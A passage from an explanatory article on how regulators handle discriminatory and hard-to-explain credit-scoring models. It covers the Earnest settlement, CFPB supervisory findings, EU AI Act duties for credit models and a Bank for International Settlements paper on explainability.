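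Earnest used a scorecard for refinancing whose variables and weights people had chosen. Until September 2017, it included the average default rate linked to the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected both approvals and interest rates. Investigators could trace the disparity to this input because the scorecard gave it its own subscore. But a readable scorecard did not protect applicants if, as the attorney general alleged, the company never tested it for disparate impact.

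The allegations about human decisions were similar to the problem of the 12 women. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions to the model, but until 2018 underwriters could override the model themselves. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider without explaining how to balance them, and the company had no practice for recording exceptions. It later designed another model partly to replicate these decisions.

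The reasons given in refusal letters were also a problem. Employees chose them from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out education variables the models used, so they picked another reason from the list. When software that generated reasons automatically failed to find one, an employee had to work out, "without insight" into the model, why it had refused the applicant.

Earnest agreed to stop using college default rates and school rankings, and to stop automatically refusing noncitizens without a green card. It has to test its models every year and keep an inventory of their training data, their parameters and the dates when each was in use. It has to document each decision and keep the records for four years, nearly twice as long as Regulation B requires for consumer applications. Its policies must include methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting and to validate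 each reason in each refusal letter.

The settlement does not order Earnest to reconsider any past applications. The attorney general may distribute some of the $2.5 million to consumers but doesn't have to. Earnest could in principle recalculate scores without the college variable, as the invented lender did, if it still has the data. It could not do the same for undocumented overrides, because computation could not recover a rule for them.

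### Models with more than a thousand inputs

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at unnamed credit card lenders, and concluded that some of the scoring models contributed to the disparities. The examiners then built alternative models with freely available software, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of machine learning. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

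The supervisors directed the lenders to search for alternatives, document the business need that each model served, and set standards for judging whether a model met that need. They could do all this without being able to state either model's rule. To find a better model, they needed only data and a way to compare results.

Some auto lenders used models with more than a thousand inputs. Examiners found that these lenders had no process for adequately reviewing inputs before the models used them. The lenders kept inputs that seemed to add any accuracy, without measuring how much, even when those inputs might predict a protected trait. They also hadn't checked whether their method for choosing refusal reasons was accurate. Examiners ordered them to review the inputs and validate the reasons.

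The CFPB mentions no compensation and no review of past refusals. Orders to improve the next model are much easier to carry out than orders to find everyone the old model wronged. Since Regulation B changed in July 2026, federal examiners have less basis for ordering a search for less discriminatory models, but the findings about refusal reasons rest on requirements that still apply.

### The European Union's duties for credit models

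The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it, and a bank that builds a model for its own lending is both.

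As a provider, the bank has to write technical documentation before it puts the model into service and keep that documentation for ten years. The documentation covers the model's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the test results. The model must also support the automatic logging described earlier. For a model made of several hundred trees, the "general logic" may be a description of how boosting works and which inputs the model uses. An auditor would learn something from that description but couldn't use it to calculate B's score.

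The bank also has to design the model so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its outputs, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse a result. As a deployer, the bank has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act allows them to use interpretation tools, so it doesn't require a model that a person could apply by hand.

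National financial supervisors will normally enforce these duties for banks, though a country can choose another authority. The European Central Bank remains responsible for the financial soundness of the eurozone's largest banks, and national authorities must tell it about anything relevant they find. Supervisors can demand the documentation and training data. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

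### Whether weak explanations should rule out a model

Supervisors disagree on how well a bank must be able to explain a model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) compares guidelines from several countries. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available. The comparison includes the US guidance of 2011, which SR 26-2 has since replaced.

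The authors work at the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, but the views are their own. They argue that many existing guidelines assume a degree of explanation that is not possible for the most complex models. They also point out the irony that, when models are ranked by risk, one that nobody can explain is likely to get a high rating, which brings stricter requirements for explanation.

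The paper argues that explanation tools don't solve the problem, because an explanation can change after a tiny change in the data, and supervisors have no accepted measure of whether it is correct. It suggests requiring several tools at once, since one may not be informative enough.

But they also argue against banning every model that falls short. Supervisors could allow a complex model if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, if its shortfall in explainability is limited, and if the bank adds safeguards. These include frequent tests of whether results stay consistent, human oversight, automatic shutoffs for extreme situations, and readiness to withdraw the model quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit their use to certain kinds of loans or set a stricter minimum for the capital requirement they calculate.

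The performance test is sensible and would rule out complexity that adds almost nothing to performance. A lender could make a serious case for boosted trees if their gain were as large as the one in Taiwan, though much would depend on which simple model the supervisor compared them with.

The proposed safeguards mostly protect future applicants. A bank that halts a faulty model stops wrongly refusing people, but it still has to find those it has already refused. A supervisor who allows an opaque lending model could therefore also ask the bank to show in advance how it would reassess old applications if the model turned out to be wrong. The bank might keep a readable scorecard for this. Some of the scorecard's decisions would differ from those of the tree-based model, but it would give the bank and the supervisor a stated rule to start from.
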